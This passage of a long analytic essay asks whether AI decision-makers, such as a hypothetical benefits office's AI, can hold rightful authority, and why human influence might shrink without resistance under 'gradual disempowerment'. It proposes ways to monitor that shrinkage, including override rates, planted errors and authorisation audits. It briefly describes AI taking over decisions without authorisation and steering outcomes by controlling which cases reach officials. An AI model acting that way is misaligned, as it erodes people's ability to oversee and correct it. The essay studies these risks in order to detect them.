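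Raz's theory can answer part of this objection, because people have reason to treat others as equals. If obeying a democratic law is the best way to do that, the law passes Raz's test, and an AI that overrode the law might fail it even if its housing policy were better. But *Legitimacy, Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that the test does not capture what makes a democracy's authority legitimate.

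Critics also ask why an equal say should take priority over other kinds of justice. If the elected council's rules would cause a thousand evictions that an AI's rules would prevent, the affected families might reasonably care more about keeping their homes than about who wrote the rules.

On Christiano's view, the elected assembly has authority in its own right, and the offices and courts that carry out its decisions have authority as its instruments, so not every claim to authority requires a vote. An AI could presumably be such an instrument too, as long as it applied rules the assembly had chosen.

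### Being able to understand and take part

People can also lose influence over decisions that serve them well. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher uses "algocracy" for a system in which computer algorithms structure and limit how people take part in decisions. He argues that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by leaving less room for both.

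Danaher describes an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is shelf space. Workers know the system's purpose and can see that it saves time, but they cannot find anything without it. He thinks public offices could reach the same position by adopting one useful system after another. Knowing only that a system tends to produce good results would not be enough to make its authority rightful, because people must be able to examine and question the factors it uses.

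On Raz's view, people don't need this kind of understanding if they have good evidence that they do better by following an authority. Danaher himself thinks results matter as well as procedures. Algorithms can find tax evasion that understaffed agencies miss, and if their designers are careful, they may be less biased than officials. He therefore weighs the loss of understanding against these gains, and doubts that blocking the systems altogether would be right. Claimants at stage 1 of the benefits office never took part in decisions either, but they could ask an official for her reasons.

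Lazar argues that power must serve a good purpose, follow proper procedures, and be held by people who have a right to it. For governing power, he thinks that right comes from democratic authorisation. Ordinary citizens must also be able to find out whether power meets these conditions. In his example, a town uses a computer to pick 100 litter constables at random, in secret and without keeping a record. When one of them tells a resident to pick up some litter, she cannot establish that he has any authority, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give him any.

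Lazar thinks citizens need to know what rules and evidence a system uses, whether it treats like cases alike, and who authorised it. These explanations are not mainly technical, and in 2022 he thought they were within reach. In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), he is more pessimistic about the most powerful AI systems and finds it very hard to see how they could meet even basic criteria of legitimacy.

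Raz and Lazar both think people must be able to check on an authority, but they want people to check different things. Raz thinks people need only establish that the authority helps them. Lazar thinks people would have good reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator, just because he is a dictator. Someone who thinks such a dictator should stay in power will probably find Raz's case for AI more convincing.

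### Does using a service count as consent?

The English philosopher John Locke argued in 1690 that people are naturally free and equal, so no adult has to obey another without agreeing to it. Since few people expressly agree to their government, he suggested that many do so tacitly. At a board meeting, for instance, members who stay silent when the chair asks for objections have agreed to the proposal. A. John Simmons thinks silence counts as consent only if everyone understands it that way, it is clear when and how to consent, consenting is not difficult, and objecting does not harm the objector too much.

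Hume rejected the view that people consent to a government by continuing to live under it. He compared them to a man carried aboard a ship asleep, who can leave only by jumping into the sea and does not agree to obey the captain by staying. A defender of Locke can reply that agreements made to avoid something terrible often bind people, as when soldiers promise to lay down their arms if the enemy spares them. But the soldiers know they are making a promise, while the man on the ship may not have agreed to anything.

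A claimant who fills in the benefits office's online form is much like the man on the ship. She sees the form as a request for money, and she may lose her home if she refuses to use it. Utah's acne patients come closer to consenting, because they sign up and can see a doctor instead, but they are accepting a treatment rather than anyone's right to rule them.

In Lea Brilmayer's version of the board meeting example, a window washer swings in through the window and proposes a date for the next meeting. The members' silence doesn't bind them, because he had no standing to propose anything. Something similar happens when a software update at the benefits office starts filling in the AI's answer and treats an official's inaction as agreement. The vendor had no standing to propose a new way of deciding claims.

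Hardly any government has everyone's actual consent, though, so requiring it would undermine the authority of almost all governments as well as that of AI. An AI without such consent would be no less legitimate on this count than the official it replaced.

### Approval that comes afterwards

Suppose that after twenty years, nine in ten claimants say that the AI should decide. Their approval might be evidence that the arrangement is good. That evidence is weaker if many of them would have come to approve of a bad arrangement too, and if nine in ten would have, it is no evidence at all. Familiarity and a sense of inevitability can make people view an arrangement more favourably even when it has not improved. An AI could add to this effect if it also answered claimants' questions about its own decisions.

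Approval might instead give the AI permission to decide. Lazar compares authorisation to consent and thinks it must be informed, public and open to withdrawal. If a man borrows his neighbour's car without asking, she can later drop her complaint and let him use it again, but he still took it without permission. Likewise, claimants' approval might authorise the AI's future decisions, but could not authorise those it made over the previous twenty years. Even for future decisions, approval would mean little if the office no longer employed anyone who could take the work back.

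Still, approval can't be worthless merely because the arrangement helped produce it. Democracies teach children to value voting, and few lasting institutions would meet such a strict standard. The philosopher Anna Stilz holds that a state's rule must reflect its people's judgments and priorities, which helps explain why it seems wrong for one country to annex part of another even if it governs the territory well. Her view apparently allows that rule that began without consent could become justified if people came to affirm it.

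It is therefore important to find out whether people would still approve if they knew how their approval arose and had seen an alternative. The office could return one district's claims to officials for a year, publish the error rates and waiting times for both systems, and then hold a binding vote on whether to keep the AI.

### The benefits office at stages 3 to 5

*At stage 3*, the AI's answer stands unless an official changes it. If the office drifted into this arrangement, Christiano's and Lazar's views both count against it, because officials still hold the decision under the rules and nobody entitled to change those rules has done so. Even Raz's test supports the AI less than its accuracy suggests, because officials' reasons include a duty to follow the rules. If the legislature had openly approved the same arrangement, most of these objections would disappear. On Christiano's view,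 applying it to foreign residents without a vote would still be a problem, and so would letting the company choose how much doubt is enough to reject a claim.

*At stage 4*, officials only hear appeals. If they decide these independently, claimants can contest the AI's decisions, and the results give at least partial evidence of how often the AI is wrong. This helps justify the AI's authority on both Lazar's and Raz's views. For Danaher, much would depend on whether the officials understood the AI's decisions well enough to question them.

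*At stage 5*, the AI hears appeals too, and its authority becomes doubtful even on Raz's view. It may be as accurate as before, but claimants can no longer know that without some other check. The office could restore much of Raz's case by having people outside it regularly decide a random sample of claims afresh. Lazar would also want those people, or someone else accountable to the public, to be able to overturn the AI's decisions and end its role. Danaher's objection would remain if claimants still could not understand the decisions or take part in making them.

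## What would let human influence shrink without resistance?

An AI at stage 5 may have no good claim to authority, but it will go on deciding unless someone objects. Claimants can complain, sue, go to a newspaper, or vote for a party that promises to bring officials back. "Gradual Disempowerment" (Kulveit and colleagues) assumes that for many years people mostly don't do these things, or do them without success. Seven conditions could explain why.

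| Condition | How it would reduce resistance | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No single moment of decision | Opponents have no date, vote or person to organise around | Plausible |
| Distrusted human officials | People compare the AI with someone they think is worse | Plausible |
| A human who still signs | People believe that a person is in charge | Shown |
| Harms spread thin or hidden | People who lose out don't know it, or think they are the only ones | Shown |
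| Lost skills and exits | Going back becomes slow, costly or impossible | Plausible |
| Objectors who think they are alone | Each waits for others to object | Plausible |
| Institutions that don't need people's cooperation | Refusing to cooperate costs the institution little | Conjectural |

"Shown" means someone has documented the condition in real automated systems. "Plausible" means the condition has decent evidence from experiments or human institutions but little about AI decision-makers, and "conjectural" means the case for it rests mostly on argument. Resistance can fail even when some of the seven conditions are absent. Under Robodebt, officials could still check debts by hand, but the scheme lasted more than three years.

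### No single moment of decision

A change is hard to oppose when it has no clear date or person responsible. A bill has a date and a sponsor, and England's A-level grades came out on a single morning. But if officials in a benefits office read slightly fewer files each month, a journalist has nothing to report on any particular day. Abiri calls it "governance by no one" when AI decisions come without reasons, an identifiable author or a real chance of reconsideration. Someone who wants to complain about such a decision doesn't know whom to complain to.

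The evidence includes few good examples of power that grew without anyone authorising it. Tennis players got used to the cameras in small steps, but a governing body approved each step, and officials had approved most of the other systems that people accepted or refused. Growth without approval would also leave the fewest records, so it is hard to know how common it is.

An expiry date is an easy way to remove this condition. Utah's agreement with Nolla has one, so officials will have to renew the pilot, change it or let it lapse, and opponents know when to object.

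### Officials whom people distrust

People often judge an AI by comparing it with whoever would make the decision instead. That helps explain why some people rate AI above their elected representatives, or a traffic camera above a police officer. A government that neglects its offices could therefore make AI more welcome without improving the AI.

Distrust of human decision-makers doesn't always make people more willing to choose AI, though. In Chugunova and Luhan's experiment, players who had reason to suspect the human decision-maker of favouritism chose the algorithm no more often. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) also argues that AI has no legitimacy of its own and borrows it from the people and institutions that use it. If so, people who distrust a housing office should distrust its AI too. Distrust of an institution could therefore make people more open to independent AI but not to the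 institution's own. A tenant who thinks the office is against her might welcome a second opinion from the chatbot on her phone, but see the office's AI as a new way for the same people to excuse their decisions.

The condition would weaken if officials became fairer and easier to reach, or if the AI failed badly enough to lose its advantage. *The Digital Gorilla* warns that such a failure can also damage the institution.

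### A human who still signs

In 1380 the first Ming emperor of China abolished the post of chief minister so that he alone would decide. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) describes how secretaries then began attaching a suggested reply to each document, because no emperor could read everything that reached the palace. The emperor kept the sole right to approve replies in red ink, but according to the dynasty's official history, he approved whatever the secretaries proposed.

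Niu argues that AI drafts put officials in the emperor's position. An official can approve a draft with a click, but to reject it she has to go back to the file and write a new answer. She takes the blame if she overrules the AI and is wrong, whereas she can blame the AI if she follows a bad draft. Either way, the public takes her signature to mean that a person decided.

This is an analogy, but other evidence supports both parts. Polish clerks almost never changed the computer's profiles, and Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants were content with an official who mostly passed on a computer's answer.

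In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) imagines governments that rely on AI far more capable than today's. Sahoo argues that people trust an AI most in matters too complex for anyone to check, because its answers look objective and nobody can show otherwise, and calls this the "legitimacy paradox". Sahoo also describes "legitimacy laundering", in which an institution lets people register objections but hardly ever acts on them. Being able to object reassures the public, which lets the institution hand more decisions to AI.

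Sahoo offers no data for either argument. Martin and Waldman's surveys partly fit the second, since people rated companies' decisions more highly when they read that a review board would hear appeals. If the board often corrected mistakes, though, the higher ratings would be reasonable.

Human reviewers can also exercise real judgment. The doctors who check Utah's prescription-renewal AI disagree with it far more often than the Polish clerks overruled their computer, though checking it is the doctors' job. Niu recommends adding some deliberate friction to approval. For example, the benefits office could have officials decide one file in twenty before they see the AI's answer.

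### Harm that nobody sees whole

Engin and colleagues point out that a welfare system can disadvantage a group even if people can challenge every decision. Suppose the benefits office's AI wrongly refuses 2% of claims in general but 4% of claims from lone parents. Out of 10,000 lone parents, 400 wrongly lose support instead of 200. Each of them can appeal, but none can tell from their own letter that lone parents are wrongly refused more often, because working that out requires access to all the files.

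People suffered separately for years under Robodebt, in the Dutch benefits scandal and in Polish job centres, while students in England could compare their grades and got them overturned within days. Publishing error rates by group would therefore make resistance easier by showing people that others have the same problem, as would lawyers or journalists who collect cases from many people.

Niu also looked for signs that digital government hides failures, using data from ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. For each country and year, Niu checked whether a public database recorded any AI incidents and compared this with a United Nations index of online public services, which runs from 0 to 1. When a country's index rose by 0.1, the chance of a recorded incident the following year was about 10 percentage points lower.

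This is weak evidence. The main result rests on 80 observations and misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. A second calculation meets that threshold but uses only six of the countries. Niu acknowledges that governments with better online services may simply be safer. The database also records failures by private companies, which a government could do little to hide through its own website.

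### Lost skills and exits

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that handing decisions to AI takes away people's influence permanently only when they no longer have a realistic way to restore it. A benefits office can return to human decisions if it still has trained officials, files that a person can read and a contract that lets it leave the vendor. England's government still had teachers' grades to fall back on.

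Skills are probably the easiest of these to lose without noticing. The colonoscopy study that Shaw and Nave cite may be an example, but it covers only one procedure.

Sahoo tries to calculate how an institution's ability to challenge AI would decline:

next year's capacity = this year's capacity × (1 − 0.08 × share of decisions handed to AI − 0.09 if the capacity goes unused)

If an office hands every decision to AI and nobody practises making them, it loses 17% of its remaining capacity each year. After ten years it has about 16% left (0.83¹⁰). In Sahoo's simulations, institutions reach a point of no return after about 18 years, and safeguards such as a register of objections delay that only to about 25 years.

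These figures are not forecasts, because the equation has no term for training or hiring. Capacity can therefore never rise, and the decline follows from that assumption. The rates are also weakly supported, since one source Sahoo cites for the loss of unused skills is titled *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*. A real office that lost skilled officials could train new ones, but it would need people who could still teach the work and someone willing to defend the budget. It could avoid the problem by permanently leaving one district's claims to officials, though decisions there would be slower.

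### Objectors who think they are alone

Even people who notice a problem and could still fix it may each wait for someone else to speak. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) defined a person's threshold as the number of others she has to see protesting before she joins in, and showed how much can depend on one person.

If 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 starts protesting alone. The person with threshold 1 sees one protester and joins. That makes two, which is enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are protesting.

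If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first protester still acts, but nobody joins, so the protest stops at one person. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51.

In Granovetter's notation, F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and r is the share protesting at a given moment. The share protesting a moment later is F(r), so the protest stops growing when F(r) = r. Once 1% are protesting, the protest keeps growing in the original crowd, where F(1%) is 2%, but stops growing in the altered crowd, where F(1%) is 1%.

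A newspaper would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as one troublemaker among solid citizens, though 99 of the 100 people are the same in both. Granovetter concludes that it is risky to infer what individuals want from what a group does. A benefits office with one complaint on file might be full of people who would complain if two others did.

Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, describe a starker case, in which everyone in a group would join a single protester but nobody will go first. They then simulated people who sometimes join a little before or after their thresholds are reached, and found that this small amount of randomness often restarts a protest that would otherwise have stalled.

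In one version of Macy and Evtushenko's formula, someone with threshold 2 who sees one protester has a 45% chance of joining anyway. The altered crowd has two such people, so the chance that at least one of them joins at the next step is about 70%. Hidden opposition may therefore be less stable than the original example suggests, especially in large groups, where they found stronger effects. But people in these simulations can all see how many others have joined, which claimants opening letters at home can't do.

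The economist Timur Kuran explains that people with the same opinion may not know they agree, because social pressure leads them to misrepresent what they want. He calls this "preference falsification". Every person who pretends to support a regime makes it look more popular, which increases the pressure on everyone else. A small event can then lead many people to reveal their opposition at once. Kuran applied this idea to the Iranian revolution of 1979 and the fall of communism in Eastern Europe in 1989. He cited a survey in which 76% of East Germans said their revolution had taken them completely by surprise, and only 5% said they had expected it a year earlier.

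Niu retells a Chinese story about how rulers can create such pressure. A chancellor who was planning a revolt brought a deer to court and called it a horse. Some officials agreed, some kept quiet and some said it was a deer. The chancellor had the last group prosecuted, and the remaining officials learned that they could be punished for telling the truth.

Americans don't seem to be hiding their views of AI in general. Polls find that most think it is developing too fast, and anyone who reads the polls can see that this view is common. Officials are more likely to hide their doubts at work, where calling a new tool unreliable may make them look slow or obstructive. In Walker and colleagues' experiments, people who disliked an arrangement were more willing to try to change it when told of a vote against it. A secret ballot of staff might have the same effect, but none of this research has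 tested that with an AI decision-maker.

### Belief, resignation and powerlessness

People who don't object to an AI's decisions may think it has a right to make them, or they may have given up. Nora Draper and Joseph Turow use the term "digital resignation" for a similar attitude to personal data, in which people want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. In a 2015 survey of about 1,500 Americans by Turow, Draper and Michael Hennessy, 58% wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online but accepted that they had little. Draper and Turow argue that companies encourage this feeling, for example through jargon and misleading names for their policies.

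Resigned people still know what they want, but the political theorist Steven Lukes argued in *Power* (1974) that the most effective power prevents people from forming grievances by shaping what they know and want. This is hard to test because a lack of complaint could reflect either hidden domination or contentment.

In *Power and Powerlessness* (1980), John Gaventa asked why poor coal miners in an Appalachian valley had protested so little despite their many grievances. A British-owned company controlled most of the land. Its control over jobs and homes made protest dangerous, and the miners had learned from earlier defeats not to try. Gaventa also looked at what happened when the company's hold weakened, because if people then began to make demands, their earlier quiet was unlikely to have been contentment.

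The anthropologist and political scientist James Scott objected that researchers often mistake outward compliance for acceptance. Scott lived in a Malaysian rice-growing village in the late 1970s, after combine harvesters had taken away much of the harvest work that poor families relied on. The poor deferred in public to the richer farmers who hired the machines, but privately they mocked these farmers, worked slowly and stole rice, and some women tried to hold back their labour at planting time. The Polish clerks who steered interviews to get the profile they wanted resisted in a similar way. The harvesters stayed in the village even though the poor villagers did not accept them.

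A thought experiment would help distinguish these explanations. Suppose the benefits office's AI orders claimants to repay money, and one day the office loses the power to collect it.

| Explanation of quiet | What the claimant thinks | What she would probably do |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in legitimacy | The AI has a right to decide | Keep paying |
| Resignation | The order is wrong, but objecting is useless | Stop at once |
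| Powerlessness | It has never occurred to her that she could refuse | Keep paying until she sees others stop |
| Hidden dissent | The order is wrong, and she has been evading it where she can | Stop, and say so openly |

Before that day, the payment records of the first three could look identical. Only the claimant who believes in the AI's authority is evidence that this authority has come to feel legitimate.

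### Institutions that no longer need people

The first six conditions concern what people notice, believe or are able to do. The seventh doesn't depend on legitimacy, so it would let human influence shrink even if everyone objected. A government that taxed AI companies instead of workers, and policed its streets with machines, would lose little if its citizens thought it had no right to rule.

Kulveit and colleagues expect culture to change as well. Until now, a way of life that left people unable to support themselves has tended to die out. If AI does the work and produces most of what people read and watch, ideas that are bad for people would no longer tend to die out this way. States could also use AI's influence over culture in ways that make it harder for citizens to organise.

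No state has reached this point, so the evidence still comes mainly from the comparison with oil-funded states. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, repeats the comparison and urges governments to pass the tax before they lose the incentive to look after their people. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are high-income countries that spend much of their oil money on public jobs and services. Their example suggests that rulers who don't need tax revenue may still spend money to keep the public's goodwill, perhaps because they still rely on human soldiers and police.

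### Would everyone lose influence, or only most people?

The most detailed criticism of gradual disempowerment concerns this last condition. In *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, the researcher Tom Davidson accepts that states may care less about citizens whose work they don't need. But he doubts that *everyone* would lose power if AI systems are aligned, meaning they reliably do what the people in charge of them want.

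Davidson argues that wages would disappear but income from property would not. The minority who own companies and land would grow rich, with AI managing their investments, and their spending would also strongly influence what culture AI produces. The few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers where things were heading, and would have strong reasons to cooperate to keep control. Davidson guesses that a world in which all humans lose power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

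Kulveit replied that formal power often stops being real power. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but he has very little say in how the government spends the money. Property rights depend on a state to enforce them, and culture shapes what rich people want too, so wealth doesn't protect them from bad ideas. An AI that works for a ministry would also serve the ministry's interests, which may differ from the minister's. Another reply was that leaders might knowingly accept a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for their lifetimes and AI takes over afterwards.

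The example of the King supports Kulveit less than it seems to, because English kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I lost a civil war and was executed, and James II lost his throne in the Revolution of 1688. If the comparison holds, people who stand to lose power will fight to keep it.

Much of this dispute hardly matters to a claimant, because she loses her influence whether control passes to AI systems or to a few dozen people who own them. Davidson thinks the second outcome is a real danger. The criticism makes it seem less likely that humanity as a whole would lose control, but this condition still mostly holds for ordinary citizens.

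Davidson also argues that handing decisions to AI could be good for people. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes the related point that people might keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling AI. An office whose AI reliably follows rules that voters chose and can change may give voters more influence than one whose officials ignore those rules.

Davidson's most hopeful argument is that a gradual process gives people time to understand it and respond. That is true if they notice the process, can still compare it with something else, and know that others object. Each of the first six conditions is a way one of these requirements could fail.

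### Organised opposition in 2026

AI met public resistance in the United States in 2026. In September, the country's two largest school districts announced bans on students' use of generative AI, as Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026). New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students.

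On 12 November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). The complaint cites cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings that AI could destroy humanity. It relies on California's laws against unfair business practices (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). The groups sued shortly after the Democrats, who stress the need to regulate AI, won back control of Congress in the midterm elections.

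These events are good evidence against the idea that people will accept whatever AI companies do, but they happened where most of the seven conditions were absent. The lawsuit names five companies, and its plaintiffs are campaigning organisations rather than isolated objectors. Teachers can still run a class without a chatbot, and schools depend on the cooperation of parents.

But neither dispute is about an AI that decides people's claims. The school bans concern a tool that students choose to use. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) stresses bioweapons and cyberattacks, which people can picture without knowing how a housing office works. Someone could support both the bans and the lawsuit without ever asking who had read her file.

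Sahoo's idea of legitimacy laundering could explain this opposition away, because a court that hears the objectors and rules against them might make AI development look more legitimate. But if silence and protest both count as signs that people are losing influence, nothing could count against the theory. Whether objections change what institutions do is a more useful test. The lawsuit is only weeks old and may fail, but the school districts have already shown that large public institutions can still refuse a technology their students were using.

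## What signs could be monitored?

A slow change in who decides claims would be less visible than a ban or a lawsuit, so someone would have to measure it, preferably starting before it began. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) observe in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* that there are no widely accepted metrics for tracking how people lose the capacity to decide things together. But researchers and regulators have made several proposals, and offices, courts and AI companies already hold much of the data.

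### Measures that others have proposed

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures for each part of society where they expect people to lose influence. For the economy, they would track AI's share of national income separately from the shares of labour and capital, and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems. For culture, they would track how much widely consumed content comes from AI. Their political measures include the complexity of new laws, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand them. *Tracking AI Influence*, a small public website, is meant to collect indicators of this kind.

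Many of these figures measure how widely people use AI, not how much influence they have lost. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a short online post, gives the example of people who have AI write all their code. They have not necessarily lost any power, and many would call it a gain. The post suggests also interviewing the people concerned.

Moon and Boudreaux, of the American research organisation RAND, look at which groups can settle a decision. They build on social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions, in which a decisive coalition is a group that can determine the outcome whatever everyone else wants. A minimal coalition is a decisive one with no members to spare. Suppose a panel of five officials decides housing appeals by majority. Any three can settle a case, which makes ten minimal coalitions, all human. If AI systems take two of the seats, only one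 of the ten is still all human. If they take three, they can settle every case by themselves, and the two remaining people need an AI's vote to settle any case.

The measure depends on knowing who really decides. On paper, an official at stage 3 of the benefits office can still settle every claim. An AI can also influence a vote by shaping which options people see, which Moon and Boudreaux call agenda control. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux suggests more practical measures: how often people override the AI, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks the AI handles. Boudreaux and Moon are also developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making.

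The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has produced a more practical checklist, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). Institutions use it to assess for themselves whether they record every override, test staff without the system, insert artificial errors and offer accessible appeals. The checklist calls for them to report their figures to management but does not mention publishing them.

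### Seven signs

The signs in the table cover officials, claimants and the wider public. Any of them could mislead someone who looked at it alone.

| Sign | What it would show | Who holds the data | Does anyone collect it now? | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Whether reviewers still correct the AI | The office that uses the system | Some offices do, but few publish it | It falls both when the AI improves and when reviewers stop checking |
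| Appeals filed and won | Whether people contest decisions, and how often they are right | Offices and tribunals | Usually, though counts may mix AI and human decisions | It falls when people give up |
| Gap between people's own approval and their guess at others' | Whether support rests on a mistake about what others think | Survey researchers | In scattered studies, mostly about using AI | Guesses drift towards the middle |
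| Share of automated decisions traceable to an authorising decision | Whether anyone entitled to do so gave the AI its power | Offices' legal and purchasing departments | Apparently not | One vague law can cover everything |
| Performance when the AI is withdrawn | Whether people could take the work back | Employers | In experiments, seldom at work | Some lost skills do not matter |
| Authority projection in chat logs | Whether users treat a chatbot as their superior | AI companies | Anthropic has published figures | Role play, and changes in users and topics |
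| Repeated poll questions | Whether opinion is moving | Polling organisations | Yes, mostly about AI in general | Small changes in wording move the answers |

### What a falling override rate means

If we ignore correct answers that reviewers change by mistake, the formula is:

override rate = AI's error rate × share of errors that reviewers catch

Suppose the benefits office's AI is wrong on 10% of claims and officials catch 80% of its errors, so they override 8% of its answers. A year later, the override rate has fallen to 2%. The AI may have improved, or the officials may be checking its answers less carefully.

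| | AI's error rate | Errors caught | Override rate | Claims decided wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 80% | 8% | 2% |
| A year later, with a better AI | 2.5% | 80% | 2% | 0.5% |
| A year later, with inattentive officials | 10% | 20% | 2% | 8% |

In an office that decides 10,000 claims a year, that is the difference between 50 wrong decisions and 800. Real figures are just as ambiguous. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases, which could reflect a good system or careless officers.

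The office can tell attentive officials from inattentive ones by planting known errors. It slips 100 files with wrong answers into the queue and removes them before any letter goes out. Attentive officials will catch about 80 of them and inattentive ones about 20. Even 20 planted files would usually be enough, since the expected counts would be 16 and 4. The office can then estimate the AI's error rate by dividing the override rate by the share of planted errors caught. If the override rate is 2%, the estimate is 2.5% with attentive officials (2% / 80%) and 10% with inattentive ones (2% / 20%).

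Airport software already does something similar by adding fictional weapons to X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments, then telling the screener whether she spotted them. The EDPS presents this as a way to keep people alert, because vigilance declines when real errors are rare. A better AI could therefore make its reviewers less attentive, so the override rate may fall both because the AI has improved and because reviewers are paying less attention.

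The estimate will be too low if the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones. Suppose the AI is wrong on 10% of claims, and officials catch 80% of planted errors but only 20% of the AI's own. The office would conclude that the AI is wrong on only 2.5% of claims. This could well happen, because *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch AI agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone. The office could reduce the problem by planting copies of real mistakes, such as refusals that claimants later overturned on appeal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of the cases in which the reviewer agreed with the AI.

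According to a comment on the post about measuring disempowerment, officials may notice an error but do nothing because they fear liability, or the institution may be slow to act on what they report. A fuller test would also record whether and how quickly the office corrected each planted error.

### Mistakes that surface later

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record whether they discover each defect in AI-generated work during human review, afterwards, or once the work is in use. A benefits office could keep the same record. If officials used to find most errors before letters went out, and claimants now find most of them, review has probably weakened.

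Claimants mostly expose errors by appealing, so the number of errors they expose depends on their willingness to appeal. Suppose the AI wrongly refuses 200 claims a year and an independent tribunal corrects 90% of the mistakes that reach it. If 100 of those claimants appealed, 90 would win, but if only 20 appealed, 18 would win. Successful appeals would fall by 80% even though the AI was making as many mistakes as before.

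The share of appeals that succeed doesn't solve this, because people with weak cases may also give up. An independent panel could help by deciding a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed. If many were wrong, claimants either didn't know they could win or thought it wasn't worth trying. At stage 5, where the AI also hears the appeals, few may succeed simply because the system gives the same answer twice.

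### Who gave the AI its power?

An auditor could pick 100 automated decisions at random and ask the office for the law, contract or other decision that authorises the AI to make them. The sample should include claims that officials approve without reading. European guidance, quoted in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* by Spain's data protection agency, treats a decision as automated if someone routinely applies the system's output without any actual influence on the result. At an office that drifted into stage 3, the auditor might find only a contract that allows the AI to make recommendations.

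A perfect score would not make the AI's authority rightful, or even lawful. Ministers approved Robodebt, for example, and it was still unlawful. An office's score could also rise from 0% to 100% overnight if the legislature passed a clause allowing "automated means" for any decision. The auditor should therefore check whether each document describes what the AI does now, and whether anyone approved the arrangement as a whole.

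The audit would not detect agenda control. If an AI sorts the queue so that some claims never reach an official, nobody has refused those claims, so the auditor has no decision to trace.

### Switching the AI off

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they still have the expertise and institutional knowledge to restore human decision-making.

People's results with AI are a poor guide to how they would manage without it. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), which used a board game, participants who did better with AI tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.307 among 97 people). After playing unaided, people who had previously had AI help also rated their own success higher than people who had not, although they had not reliably done better. An office that only asked its officials whether they could cope without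 AI might therefore be wrongly reassured.

In an experiment from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people with AI help did better than a control group on 12 fraction problems. After the researchers removed the AI, the people who had used it solved fewer problems than the control group and skipped more. The researchers had excluded people who could not do basic fractions, but some weak participants may have avoided exclusion by letting the AI answer for them. A second experiment addressed this issue.

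In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles. When they later worked without AI, those who had asked for its help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. People chose whether to ask, so the gap may exist only because weaker solvers asked more often.

Evidence from real work is harder to interpret. In the colonoscopy study, doctors working without AI found a type of precancerous growth in 28.4% of procedures before AI became routine and 22.4% afterward. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists three objections: the study covered only nineteen doctors, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and other measures of detection did not fall significantly. A benefits office could avoid the second problem by testing officials on equally difficult sample files each time.

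Some lost skills don't matter. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. Skill at deciding claims matters more to the office, because without it nobody can check the AI's answers or take over the AI's work if the contract ends.

### Guessing what others think

A survey could ask claimants whether the AI should decide claims, and then what share of other claimants they think would say yes. If 30% approve but the average guess is 70%, claimants think the AI has much more support than it does. Lovich, Meier and Taylor (2025), in *Leaders Assume Employees Are Excited About AI. They're Wrong*, found a similar gap at work. Among executives, 76% believed employees were enthusiastic about AI, but only 31% of individual contributors said they were.

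*Underestimation of Others' Attitudes Toward AI* (2026) found the opposite error. Across a survey and three laboratory experiments with 1,070 people in all, participants consistently underestimated how positive others were about AI, which made them less willing to adopt it. If the same is true of AI decision-makers, hidden approval may be more common than hidden dissent. But people can want to use AI without thinking it has a right to make decisions.

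A gap between actual and perceived support may also come from how people guess. Milligan (2026), in *Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action*, describes surveys by Tiede and colleagues of more than 5,000 people in Germany and the United States. In one, 4% of participants donated 1% of their household income to an environmental charity when given the chance, but the average guess was 23%. People tended to overestimate small shares and underestimate large ones. If only 10% of claimants approved of the AI, claimants might overestimate that share even if nobody was hiding an opinion. Researchers could ask the same questions about an office where people make the decisions and see whether the gap is larger for the AI.

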